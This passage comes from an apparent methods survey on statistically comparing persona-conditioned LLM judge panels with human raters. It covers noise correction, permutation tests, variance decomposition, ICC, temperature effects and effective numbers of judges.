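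Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe the human distance as a measure of natural variation, needed because groups with polarised opinions are harder to simulate. It only partly serves that purpose, because it measures sampling noise, which is somewhat greater for divided groups and much greater for small ones. Two halves of a large polarised group have almost the same shares of each answer, so the distance between them is close to zero.

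Subtracting the noise floor is also inexact, because noise does not just add to the true distance. Noise accounts for all of the measured distance when the simulator is perfect, but almost none of it when the simulator is badly wrong. For example, a unanimous panel compared with five raters from an evenly divided public has an expected measured distance of exactly 0.5, which is its true distance. Subtracting the floor of 0.19 leaves 0.31, which makes the panel look much better than it is.

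Squared distances do subtract exactly. For a two-way choice, let ĥ_i be the share of the m_i raters on item i who picked A, and p_i the panel's share. The expected value of (p_i − ĥ_i)² is the true squared distance plus h_i(1 − h_i)/m_i, and the raters' own labels are enough to estimate the extra term. The corrected quantity is

(p_i − ĥ_i)² − ĥ_i(1 − ĥ_i)/(m_i − 1).

Averaged over many items, the corrected squared distance is 0 for the perfect simulator and 0.25 (square root 0.5) for the unanimous panel. If the panel's share comes from J single labels, the same kind of term, with J in place of m_i, must also be subtracted. The correction needs at least two raters on every item, and values for single items can be negative, so only the average is meaningful.

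### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates the noise floor from the two samples. The researcher pools the human and simulated labels, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance between the groups. Repeating this many times gives the distances that would arise if all the labels came from one source.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, use 999 such shuffles to correct the Wasserstein distance. They tested whether language models can produce random draws from a known distribution, so there were no human raters and no personas. A typical task asks for one draw from a stated distribution, or for one possible output of a program that uses random numbers. They put each question to the model 100 times and compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation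 of the shuffled distances, the corrected distance is W − μ, and the z-score is

z = (W − μ) / σ.

As a check, they also scored an ordinary random number generator, which should be perfect. Its JS divergence was 0.02 rather than zero, but its z-score was −0.08, about what would be expected by chance. On tasks describing real-world random events such as network delays, GPT-5.4 had a JS divergence of 0.25 and a z-score of 19. A z-score measures evidence, though, so it grows with the sample size even if the mismatch stays the same. Z-scores are comparable only between samples of equal size, while W − μ keeps the units of the original distance.

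Their main score is the share of tasks on which a statistical test finds no difference between a model's answers and the true distribution. The threshold is lenient, since a difference counts only if its p-value is below 0.0001. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of tasks with two answers per task and 5% with 100. On a weighted coin, the simplest distribution and the closest to a choice between two replies, the average model passed 93% of the time with ten answers and 43% with 100. Passing a test on a handful of labels is therefore weak evidence that a panel matches people.

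Hong and colleagues apply the same logic to human survey data and report the result of the test instead of a distance. If Z_k of the n₁ people and Z′_k of the n₂ simulated respondents chose option k, and c_k is that option's share among all of them together, their statistic is

T = Σ_k [ (Z_k − n₁c_k)² / (n₁c_k) + (Z′_k − n₂c_k)² / (n₂c_k) ].

The statistic T compares each count with the count expected if both groups had the same preferences. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a T at least as large as the observed one.

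For example, suppose ten judges all pick A, while two of five people pick A and three pick B. Twelve of the 15 labels are A, so we expect eight A votes from the judges and four from the people. T is 0.5 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.5. A shuffle matches this only if it puts all three B labels in the group of five, which happens in 10 of 455 cases, so p = 0.022 and the test rejects equality at the 5% level. If only two people had picked B, p would have been 0.095. A test with five raters per item would thus detect a unanimous panel on only half of the evenly split items.

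Hong and colleagues ran the test on 498 survey questions chosen because Americans disagree about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered each question repeatedly after being told, for example, to answer as someone from the northeast. For every demographic group they tried, the test rejected equality on at least 75% of questions, compared with about 5% for a simulator that matched people exactly. A second test, based on the largest gap between the cumulative shares, also showed substantial misalignment in every group. The model dates from 2023 and each profile had a single attribute, so the result does not describe current models with detailed personas.

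The distance measures how large the difference between the panel and the public is, which a significance test does not. With a thousand human raters and a thousand judges, a test would usually detect a difference between a panel at 57% and a public at 50%, though few people would call that panel collapsed. With five raters, a panel that always gives the same answer would often pass. Researchers can get more from thin data by shuffling within each item and testing the average distance over all items together, but the p-value still does not measure the size of the difference.

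### Mistakes and forced choices by the human raters

All of these comparisons treat people's labels as the truth, but some labels are mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers A on an item, but each rater presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The human labels will split 90/10, and a panel that unanimously picks A will be at a distance of 0.1 from them even though it is right. A panel that also makes mistakes 10% of the time would be at a distance of zero.

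If every rater slips with the same probability e, the observed share of A votes is h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e, and solving for the true share gives

h = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

An observed share of 70% with e = 0.1 becomes 75%. The correction magnifies sampling noise, and with few raters it can give impossible results, such as turning five votes out of five for A into a share of 112.5%. It is safer to apply it to averages than to individual items.

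Estimating e requires asking the same people twice. A rater who slips 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat the earlier label on 82% of items. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon et al., 2021) estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves to separate their stable opinions from noise. Retest data can also be used to estimate the limit on how well any judge could predict one person's choices.

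A rater may also change their answer without having made a mistake, because both replies were acceptable and the form allowed only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They model each human label in three steps. A rater has a stable set of options that they would endorse on careful reflection. The set they actually endorse may differ through inattention. If the form demands one answer, they then pick one option from that set. In their notation,

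O = F·E·θ,

where θ holds the shares of the population with each stable set, the matrix E describes the errors, the matrix F describes how people pick when several options seem reasonable, and O holds the shares of the labels that the researcher sees. The model assumes that E and F are the same for all raters.

The picking step can produce a distance between a panel and a public that hold identical views. If 30% of people accept only reply A, 30% accept only B, and 40% accept either and choose at random, the labels split 50/50. A panel with the same views, whose judges choose the model's default, A, whenever both replies are acceptable, splits 70/30, so its total variation distance from people is 0.2. The distance can also be 0 when views differ, because a public that accepts either reply and chooses at random splits 50/50, as does a panel in which half the judges accept only A and half accept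 only B.

Guerdan and colleagues show that allowing for several reasonable answers can change which judge a researcher selects. They had five commercial language models rate comments for toxicity, a task with no personas, and compared the usual ways of validating a judge with a method that allows for such answers. The judge chosen by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method. A preference study can allow for several reasonable answers by letting raters and judges mark every reply they would accept, or by adding an "either is fine" option and telling everyone to use it when it applies.

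### Three panels that match for different reasons

A distance between label distributions compares only the share of each label, even with many careful raters and no noise. The table gives the average total variation distance between each example panel and an evenly divided public.

| Panel | Very large panel, human share known exactly | Ten judges, one label each, human share known exactly | Ten judges, one label each, five human raters |
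|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Fixed-choice | 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Two-camp | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

Under every version of this measure, only the default-following panel is far from the real raters. No version separates the fixed-choice panel from the coin-flip panel, and the two-camp panel scores best because it splits exactly five to five every time.

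The distance also ignores which persona gave which label. Suppose the two camps correspond to liberal and conservative profiles, and each camp chooses as real people of that description would. If the researcher swaps the profiles, so that the judges described as liberal make the conservative choices and vice versa, the panel still splits five to five on every item and every distance in the table stays the same. Computing distances within each demographic group, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues do, would detect that swap, but it would not detect a shuffle of profiles within a group, and the noise floor rises as the groups get smaller.

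## Separating persona differences from call-to-call noise

With one call per judge and item, the coin-flip and fixed-choice panels both yield 200 independent tosses of a fair coin, so no metric, including those described so far, can separate them.

Both panels produce any particular table of 200 labels with the same probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰. A metric is calculated from that table, sometimes together with human labels or the unconditioned model's labels, so the probability of getting any given value is also the same for both panels.

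The argument extends to any panel. If a panel's judges pick A with probabilities q_ij, we can replace each judge with one that draws a single label per item, using the same probability, and repeats that label on every call. The new panel has no call-to-call noise, but its single-call data have exactly the same distribution as the original panel's. Data with one call per judge and item therefore cannot establish that a panel's labels contain call-to-call noise, however many judges there are.

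A researcher can get around the limit by reading q_ij from token probabilities, where the model returns them, or by calling the judges again on some of the items. If 20 of the 200 cells (a cell is one judge paired with one item) are repeated, the fixed-choice panel reproduces its original label in all 20, while the coin-flip panel does so about once in a million attempts.

### What single calls can still reveal

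Single calls can show that some persona differences are real, because the noise in one judge's call is unrelated to the noise in another's. If two judges' labels rise and fall together across many items, their probabilities must do so too. For two different judges j and k, taken over items,

Cov(Y_ij, Y_ik) = Cov(q_ij, q_ik).

A single judge's variance includes call-to-call noise, since Var(Y_ij) = Var(q_ij) + the average of q_ij(1 − q_ij). One call per cell is enough to estimate the relations between judges, but not how firm each judge's choices are.

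The two-camp panel has strong relations of this kind. To test for them, the researcher shuffles the labels among the judges within each item, which keeps every item's tally fixed, and then recomputes the 45 pairwise agreement rates. The mean rate stays the same, but the spread of the rates may change. In the two-camp panel, every rate is 0 or 1 and the variance is 0.247, compared with about 0.012 in the shuffled tables. The coin-flip and fixed-choice panels have about the same spread as their shuffled tables. Because the tallies stay fixed, a reply that all the judges like does not count as evidence of camps.

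A judge's consistent preference can also be distinguished from noise. A judge choosing by coin flip would pick the longer reply on 18 or more of 20 items about twice in 10,000 attempts, so a judge that does this probably prefers longer replies.

The test misses any taste that follows no pattern from item to item, and the fixed-choice panel consists entirely of such tastes. Real tastes usually have some pattern, such as a liking for brevity, so a single-call dataset can give a lower limit on persona differences but not an upper one.

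### Splitting the variance and the entropy

Suppose a researcher picks a judge at random from the panel and calls it once on item i. The label is uncertain because it depends on which judge the researcher picked and on what that judge happened to choose on that call. With q̄_i as the panel's average probability, the variance splits accordingly:

q̄_i(1 − q̄_i) = average of q_ij(1 − q_ij) + average of (q_ij − q̄_i)².

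The average of q_ij(1 − q_ij) is the within-persona variance, which is call-to-call noise. The average of (q_ij − q̄_i)² is the between-persona variance. The first equals q̄_i minus the average of q_ij², and the second equals the average of q_ij² minus q̄_i², so they add up to q̄_i(1 − q̄_i).

If five judges pick A with probability 0.9 and the other five with probability 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the total variance is 0.21. The within-persona part is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17, which leaves 0.04 between personas. Most of the variance in these labels is call-to-call noise, although the two groups of judges have clearly different preferences.

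Entropy splits in the same way:

H(q̄_i) = average of H(q_ij) + I_i.

The average of H(q_ij), called the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains about a label once we know which judge gave it. The rest of the total entropy, I_i, is the mutual information between the judge's identity and the label, which is how much knowing the judge reduces our uncertainty about the label. In the example, the total of 0.88 bits splits into 0.73 bits of conditional entropy and 0.15 bits of mutual information.

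### Self-agreement minus agreement between judges

The between-persona variance also follows from two agreement rates, a judge's self-agreement and the agreement between two judges. If we average the self-agreements of judges j and k on item i and subtract their agreement with each other, the result is

(q_ij − q_ik)².

This is the correction that the excess flip rate needed, applied to two personas instead of a persona and the default. Averaged over all pairs of different judges, the squared gap equals twice the variance of their probabilities, so

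self-agreement − agreement between judges = 2 × between-persona variance.

This variance divides by J − 1 instead of J, and so estimates the variance in the larger pool the judges came from.

| Panel | Self-agreement | Agreement between judges | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Mutual information (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-following | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.29 |
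| Coin-flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed-choice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-camp | 1 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed-choice figures are what a large panel would give. The two-camp value of 0.278 exceeds 0.25, the largest possible variance for a two-way choice in a whole pool, because the panel splits exactly five to five more often than random draws from a pool would. Dividing by J gives 0.25, the variance among these ten judges alone.

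The default-following and coin-flip panels now both score zero because neither has any persona differences, although the first looked uniform and the second varied. The fixed-choice and two-camp panels both score near the maximum, because a per-item calculation does not show whether the same judges agree with each other from one item to the next.

Published agreement rates can sometimes bound the between-persona variance. In the story-similarity study by Upravitelev and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's personas repeated their own usual vote on 82.7% of runs. Self-agreement, the rate at which two runs of the same persona agree, can't exceed that share. The estimated alpha of 0.47 on single runs corresponds to about 73.5% agreement between personas, so the gap between the two rates is at most about 0.09 and the between-persona variance at most about 0.05. The same calculation gives roughly 0.05 for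 Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, a fifth of the largest possible value. These ceilings are rough because they rest on an estimated alpha.

### How five calls can create persona differences

Researchers rarely know q_ij and have to estimate it by the share of R calls that gave A, written q̂_ij. These shares vary between judges even if the judges are identical. The variance of the shares is, on average,

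between-persona variance + (within-persona variance) / R.

For the coin-flip panel with five calls per judge, the expected variance of the observed rates of picking A is 0 + 0.25/5 = 0.05. A researcher who sees some judges pick A on one call in five and others on four would conclude that they have different tastes. This spurious variance is larger than the real between-persona variance of 0.04 in the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. It would be 0.125 with two calls and 0.005 with 50.

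The calls themselves supply the correction:

B_i = [variance of q̂_ij across judges, dividing by J − 1] − [average of q̂_ij(1 − q̂_ij)] / (R − 1).

The subtracted term equals the noise on average, whatever the true probabilities. For the coin-flip panel with 20 items and five calls per cell, the average of B_i would usually fall within about 0.012 of zero, and half of such averages would be negative. Replacing negative B_i values with zero brings back the bias that the correction removed.

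The agreement gap gives the same answer without a separate correction if self-agreement counts only pairs of different calls. If a judge picks A on four calls out of five, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of different calls match, so its self-agreement is 0.6. Computing it as 0.8² + 0.2² gives 0.68, which is too high because it also counts each call as matching itself.

Mutual information has the same problem. The entropy estimated from five tosses of a fair coin averages 0.83 bits instead of 1, so a large panel of coin-flipping judges would appear to have 0.17 bits of mutual information. The Miller–Madow correction reduces this to about 0.03 bits. The researcher can also repeatedly shuffle the labels among the judges within each item, recompute the mutual information each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate.

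### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the between-persona variance as a share of the total:

ICC = between-persona variance / (between-persona variance + within-persona variance).

It is 0 for the default-following and coin-flip panels, 1 for the other two, and 0.19 for the panel with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Statistical software usually computes it from mean squares. If MSB is R times the variance of the judges' shares and MSW is the average variance of a judge's own repeated labels (dividing by R − 1), then

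ICC = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (R − 1)·MSW].

This form, often written ICC(1), includes the correction for few calls.

The ICC is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much judges disagree. If 99 judges always pick A and one always picks B, the ICC is 1, even though the panel is almost unanimous. The ICC can also be relatively low when answers rarely change between calls. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the question about interest in politics had the lowest ICC of the 15 questions (0.645) but the highest rate of identical answers between calls (92.1%), because the model gave nearly every persona the same answer. A study should therefore report the variance between personas and the variance between calls alongside the ICC.

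An ICC also depends on which differences the researcher includes. If the names of the replies are swapped on half the items, the default-following panel's probabilities are 0.95 in half of its 200 cells and 0.05 in the other half, and one ICC computed over all the cells is 0.81. All of that comes from differences between items, since the judges are identical. To measure residual homogeneity, the researcher has to compute the two variances within each item and average each across items before dividing. Xiao and colleagues, who report ICCs of 0.17 to 0.51 for self-introductions, correctly compare differences between personas with differences among one persona's three samples.

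*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the ICC for a different purpose, to measure how well one score distinguishes one reply from another. The study had no personas. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of replies 50 times each and also scored every reply 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The ICC for the scores, which treats replies as the items being rated and repeated calls as the raters, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

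Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance in scores lay within questions, which Yagubyan attributes to the judges' randomness. The two ICCs imply noise shares of 42% and 23%, both smaller than 44.7%, so the pooled figure probably also includes differences between the two judges, or between the two replies to a question. The noise share also depends on which replies were judged. All were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so scores varied little between questions, and a typical deviation of only 0.6 points within a question made up a large share of the variance. The same judges would have a higher ICC on replies of mixed quality without being any more consistent.

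### Personas, items and calls in one model

A full design has every persona judge every item several times. Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, then separates the sources of variation:

Y_ijr = μ + α_i + β_j + γ_ij + ε_ijr.

Here μ is the overall average, and α_i is how much more often the whole panel picks A on item i than it does overall. β_j is persona j's lean toward A across all items, γ_ij is its additional lean on item i, and ε_ijr is the noise of one call. The between-persona variance on an item is the variance of β plus the variance of γ. With one call per cell, γ and ε appear only as a sum, which restates the earlier proof.

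In the coin-flip panel, all the variance is in ε. In the fixed-choice and two-camp panels, it is in γ because no judge favours one name overall, apart from small chance leans in the fixed-choice panel.

Educational testing treats γ as error. An examiner wants to rank students, and a student who does unusually well on one question makes the ranking less precise. If a study uses I items and R calls, the reliability of a persona's average label is

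Var(β) / [Var(β) + Var(γ)/I + Var(ε)/(I·R)].

When applied to a preference panel, this formula counts item-specific taste as noise, though here it is part of the signal. It would give the two-camp panel a reliability of 0.

Researchers usually fit such models with a multilevel regression, which handles missing calls and unequal numbers of items. For binary labels, the regression models the log-odds of picking A, with random effects for persona, item and their interaction. Its ICC is on the log-odds scale, so it is not comparable with an ICC computed from the labels themselves. Judges that never change their answer also make the model harder to fit, because their log-odds are infinite.

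*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) fits a model of this family to the errors GPT-4.1 makes when it plays real people at temperature zero. It also decomposes those people's own answers across two survey waves, counting a person's shifts between waves as noise. The second wave serves the same purpose as a second call to a judge.

The share of variance due to personas depends heavily on what the profiles specify. *Stable Personas* (2026) gave models personas of differing intensity and scored how strongly each showed its assigned character. Persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports, and repeated conversations for 6.8%. This is close to the best case, because the profiles differed in the characteristic being scored. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed personality profiles with assigned roles and measured the traits expressed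 in the resulting dialogue. Personality explained 92.6% of the variance in neuroticism but only 25.4% in openness, where role explained 42.4%. The persona share should be far smaller for a preference judge whose profile mentions age and region and whose item concerns a neighbour's mango tree.

### A p-value of 10⁻⁸⁹ for a small effect

da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, measured both stability and variety with many repeats. They built 24 personas from every combination of two genders, two income levels, two political leanings and three personality types. Each persona had 50 agents, and each agent rated the mood of 50 city photographs on a five-step scale from negative to positive. The model was Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model that accepts images. The study yielded 59,708 ratings.

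When agents with the same persona rated the same photo, an average of 87.1% of their ratings matched the most common one (median 98%). Ratings differed between personas in a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to have higher ranks than others (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹). But persona explained only 0.78% of the variation in ranks. High-income personas rated the photos 0.28 points more positively than low-income ones, conservative personas rated them 0.10 points more negatively than progressive ones, and gender made no detectable difference.

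The p-value is so small partly because most of the ratings are near-copies. All agents ran at a temperature of 0.1 with the same random seed, so using 50 agents per persona added little independent evidence. If each persona had rated each photo once and explained the same share of the variation, the test statistic would have been about 10 instead of 490, below the average of 23 expected by chance. The low temperature also explains much of the stability, as da Silva and colleagues acknowledge.

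The 0.78% figure is limited because the test pools all the photos. It detects β, a persona's tendency to rate everything higher or lower, but misses γ, a persona's taste for particular photos. Two personas that disagreed about every photo but had the same average rating would look identical. Since 77.8% of ratings were at the ends of the scale, the total variance must have been slightly above 3 points squared. The average variance between agents of the same persona on the same photo was 0.21, or 6 to 7% of that. More than 90% of the variance therefore comes from the photos and from γ, and the published tests do not separate the two. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could compute γ's share.

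They also ran the model with no persona, five times per photo, and compared the most common rating with the human one. Without a persona, the model matched people at least as well as the 1,200 agents did on every version of the task. On the full five-step scale, its macro-F1 was 0.433 without a persona and 0.309 with one. This suggests that the personas added little of value, although the comparison is uneven because the model without a persona was run only five times per photo.

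### Permutation tests

If personas have no effect on an item, the labels on it are interchangeable. A permutation test can shuffle the J × R labels among the personas, which keeps the item's tally fixed, and compare the observed between-persona variance with the shuffled values. If two personas with three calls each give AAA and BBB, 2 of the 20 possible arrangements are as extreme, so p = 0.10. With five calls each, the most extreme result has p = 0.008. Even two calls per cell are useful if the variances are summed over all items before the observed total is compared with the shuffled totals.

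If the order of the replies varies between calls, the shuffle should swap labels only between calls that used the same order. To test whether an attribute such as income matters, the shuffle should move whole personas between groups, because 50 calls to one persona don't give the same evidence as one call to each of 50 personas.

Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, shows how the shuffling scheme can affect a result. Suresh gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the profiles of 15 students from families of low, middle or high socioeconomic status. For each profile, the models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, under three levels of stress. They also answered 16 questions about preferences, such as appetite for financial risk.

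For the mathematics, Suresh converted the reasoning behind each correct answer into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. Suresh then used PERMANOVA, a permutation test for distances, to compare the scatter between the three status groups with the scatter within them, shuffling the group labels 999 times.

| Model | Share of scatter between groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|
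| GPT-5 | 0.0004 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0020 | 0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0043 | below 0.001 |

Suresh concludes that GPT-5 collapsed completely into one identity on these questions, but the test does not show that its reasoning was the same across profiles. Dividing about 1,260 answers into three groups at random gives an expected share of about 0.0016, four times the GPT-5 figure. The p-value of 1.000 means that virtually every shuffle separated the groups more than the real labels did, which would be very unusual if the shuffles were a fair comparison. This probably happened because every profile answered the same questions, so the real groups contained the same mix of questions while the shuffled groups did not, and reasoning differs a great deal between questions. Shuffling within each question would remove the problem. GPT-5 did answer every question correctly for every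 profile, so its accuracy could not vary between them.

The profiles mattered more on the preference questions, which had no correct answer. The average effect of socioeconomic group was 0.52 to 0.58 across the three models. Part of that is noise, because with only 15 profiles and three or four options, chance alone gives an average of about 0.35 to 0.45 on Cramér's V, the measure used for the unordered questions. The results for individual questions are better evidence. Attitudes to risk, college choice and car purchases differed significantly between groups in all three models, and a repeat with 45 profiles on Claude found significant differences on nearly all the preference questions. When a preference judge chooses between two acceptable replies, the task is more like these questions than like the SAT. If one reply contains an error, the judge may behave as it would on a test.

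### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes call-to-call noise from the data, but it also makes a slight preference look like a strong one, which can change the apparent differences between personas.

Suppose that incidental differences in wording give half the judges in a coin-flip panel a 0.51 probability of picking A and the other half 0.49. At the original temperature, the between-persona variance is 0.0001 and the ICC is close to zero. At temperature zero, the first half always picks A and the second half always picks B. The variance rises to 0.25 and the ICC to 1, so the panel looks exactly like one with strong opposing opinions. If all the judges had started at 0.51 or above, the panel would have become unanimous. Temperature zero can therefore exaggerate or erase persona differences, depending on whether the judges fall on the same side of 0.5.

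Repeating the same call at temperature zero does not show whether a persona's preference is stable, because the label rarely changes. Yagubyan found that at temperature zero the share of choices that went against a judge's own majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A better check is to repeat the call with reworded profiles and with the replies in both orders, since a persona that prefers A under only one wording of its profile does not have a stable preference for A.

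Persona prompts can change many answers without producing the differences in ability they describe. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), 42 models answered reading-comprehension questions at temperature zero as students of low, middle or high ability. In the median case, personas gave different answers 23% of the time. Yet the high-ability persona was on average only 0.56 percentage points more accurate than the low-ability one, and only 8 of the 42 models ranked the three abilities correctly.

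### Dividing a budget

The right number of repeats depends on whether the researcher wants to measure one judge's preference on one item or variation in the whole panel.

A single preference can take many calls to settle. Distinguishing a judge with q_ij = 0.7 from an undecided one takes about 25 calls, which bring the standard error of the share down to 0.1. In Yagubyan's study, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Three calls raised this to about 90% and eleven to 95%. The instability was concentrated in certain questions. For each of the two judges, more than a fifth of calls went against the majority on 8 of the 29 questions, while no calls did on 8 questions for one judge and 10 for the other. The less stable half of the questions needed 15 calls to reach 90%. Some of the disagreement between calls may come from position bias instead of random sampling, because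 Yagubyan randomised the order of the replies.

Estimating the panel's between-persona variance does not require settling any single cell, since errors in separate cells average out. Let B be the between-persona variance, W the within-persona variance and N the total number of calls. If tastes follow roughly a bell curve and the cells are independent, the squared standard error of the estimate is about

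[2B²R + 4BW + 2W²/(R − 1)] / N.

More calls per cell reduce the noise term, 2W²/(R − 1), but leave fewer cells to average over, which raises 2B²R. The sum is lowest at R = 1 + W/B, which is 1/ICC. The best number of calls per cell is therefore two for a panel with an ICC of 0.5 and five for one with an ICC of 0.2. The table shows the error for N = 2,000 calls when B is 0.05 and W is 0.20.

| Calls per cell | Cells | Standard error of B |
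|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.0065 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.0085 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.012 |

The error changes little between two and 20 calls per cell, so a researcher who does not know the ICC in advance can choose five with little loss of accuracy. With one call per cell, the noise term is infinite, consistent with the proof. If the true between-persona variance is near zero, more calls per cell help, because sampling more personas adds almost nothing.

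The formula treats each cell as an independent draw. But cells that share a persona are related whenever that persona leans the same way across items, and cells that share an item are related because some items divide personas more than others. Adding items for the same ten personas, or personas for the same 20 items, therefore helps less than the formula implies. Extra money is better spent on personas and items together, unless the claim concerns only one fixed panel and set of items, in which case it can all go to more calls.

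Yagubyan suggests screening every comparison with 5 to 10 calls and using 20 to 50 for the ambiguous ones. That suits a leaderboard, but it can mislead a persona study. Some of the items on which personas disagree most in the first round will be there by chance. If the researcher keeps the high-disagreement items and reuses their first-round calls, the estimate of between-persona variance will be too high, so it must use only new calls.

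## How many distinct judges a panel is worth

The fixed-choice and two-camp panels have similarly high between-persona variance, although the fixed-choice panel contains ten unrelated sets of choices and the two-camp panel only two. Distinguishing them requires comparing the judges' choices across items. One approach is to estimate the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that would show the same diversity, or the same error, as the panel.

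### Judges that make the same mistakes

The oldest version of this count applies when every item has a correct answer. Let e_ij equal 1 if judge j gets item i wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose each judge's errors have variance σ² across items, and let ρ̄ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

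(σ²/J) · [1 + (J − 1)ρ̄].

A panel of M independent judges would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of judges:

J_eff = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ̄].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish used to measure how much precision a survey loses when its respondents resemble each other. If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, J_eff equals J, and if they are identical, it equals 1. As the panel grows, J_eff approaches 1/ρ̄, so with an average correlation of 0.4, no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

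*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two replies, one of which is known to be better, the figure was 1.99.

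Shared errors make unanimous votes less reliable than they look. On the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%).

People don't reach the full count on this measure either. Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the human answers, and they were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The labels on any one item are independent, but everyone errs more often on contested items than on easy ones, which is enough to correlate their errors. The models' 2.2 should therefore be compared with about 5, a smaller gap than the one between two and nine.

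*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a larger panel to check product data, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The panel combined seven models with three prompts each, making 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts and 0.34 between judges that used different models. By Kish's formula, three prompts on one model are worth about 1.5 judges, and even unlimited prompts would be worth fewer than two.

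### More judges, better judges

A panel with a high effective number of judges can still be inaccurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompt styles each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
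| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges made few mistakes, but they made many of them on the same items, although three different companies built them. Their panel has the lowest effective number and the best majority vote. The ten open-model judges have a much higher effective number mainly because they are wrong more often and in less predictable ways. (Part of their low score comes from ties, which Hossain and colleagues counted as mistakes and which occurred on 13% of pairs.)

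The effective number is more useful for judging how much evidence a set of votes provides. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of replies was better than another, first treating every vote as a separate observation and then counting each pair of replies once. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference was significant only when they counted every vote. It is easy to make the same mistake with 1,000 personas and 20 prompts by treating the 20,000 labels as independent, and the test will then find nearly any difference significant.

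The average correlation can also mislead because it doesn't show which judges err together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority vote got worse. The subgroup disagrees with everyone else on the affected items, which lowers the average over all pairs. The same weakness makes Kish's formula fail completely for the two-camp panel.

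### Counting patterns of disagreement

Preference items often have no correct answer. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore replace each error with a residual, the difference between a judge's label and the human label distribution. For a choice between two replies, the residual is

d_ij = Y_ij − h_i.

If 70% of people prefer A, a judge that picks A has a residual of 0.3 and a judge that picks B has one of −0.7. The similarity between judges j and k is then

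C_jk = Σ_i d_ij·d_ik / √(Σ_i d_ij² · Σ_i d_ik²).

C_jk equals 1 if judges j and k always err in the same direction and by proportional amounts, and −1 if they always err in opposite directions. When people split evenly on every item, as they do for the example panels, C_jk reduces to 2A_jk − 1, which is raw agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

In the default-following panel, the average C_jk is 0.81, and using it in place of ρ̄ in Kish's formula gives 1.2 judges. The coin-flip and fixed-choice panels have an average of 0, so the formula gives ten judges for each. In the two-camp panel, 20 pairs have a similarity of 1 and 25 pairs have −1, so the average is −1/9. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × (−1/9) = 0, so the formula divides by zero. If one judge changed sides, making the camps six and four, the formula would give 25 judges for a panel of ten.

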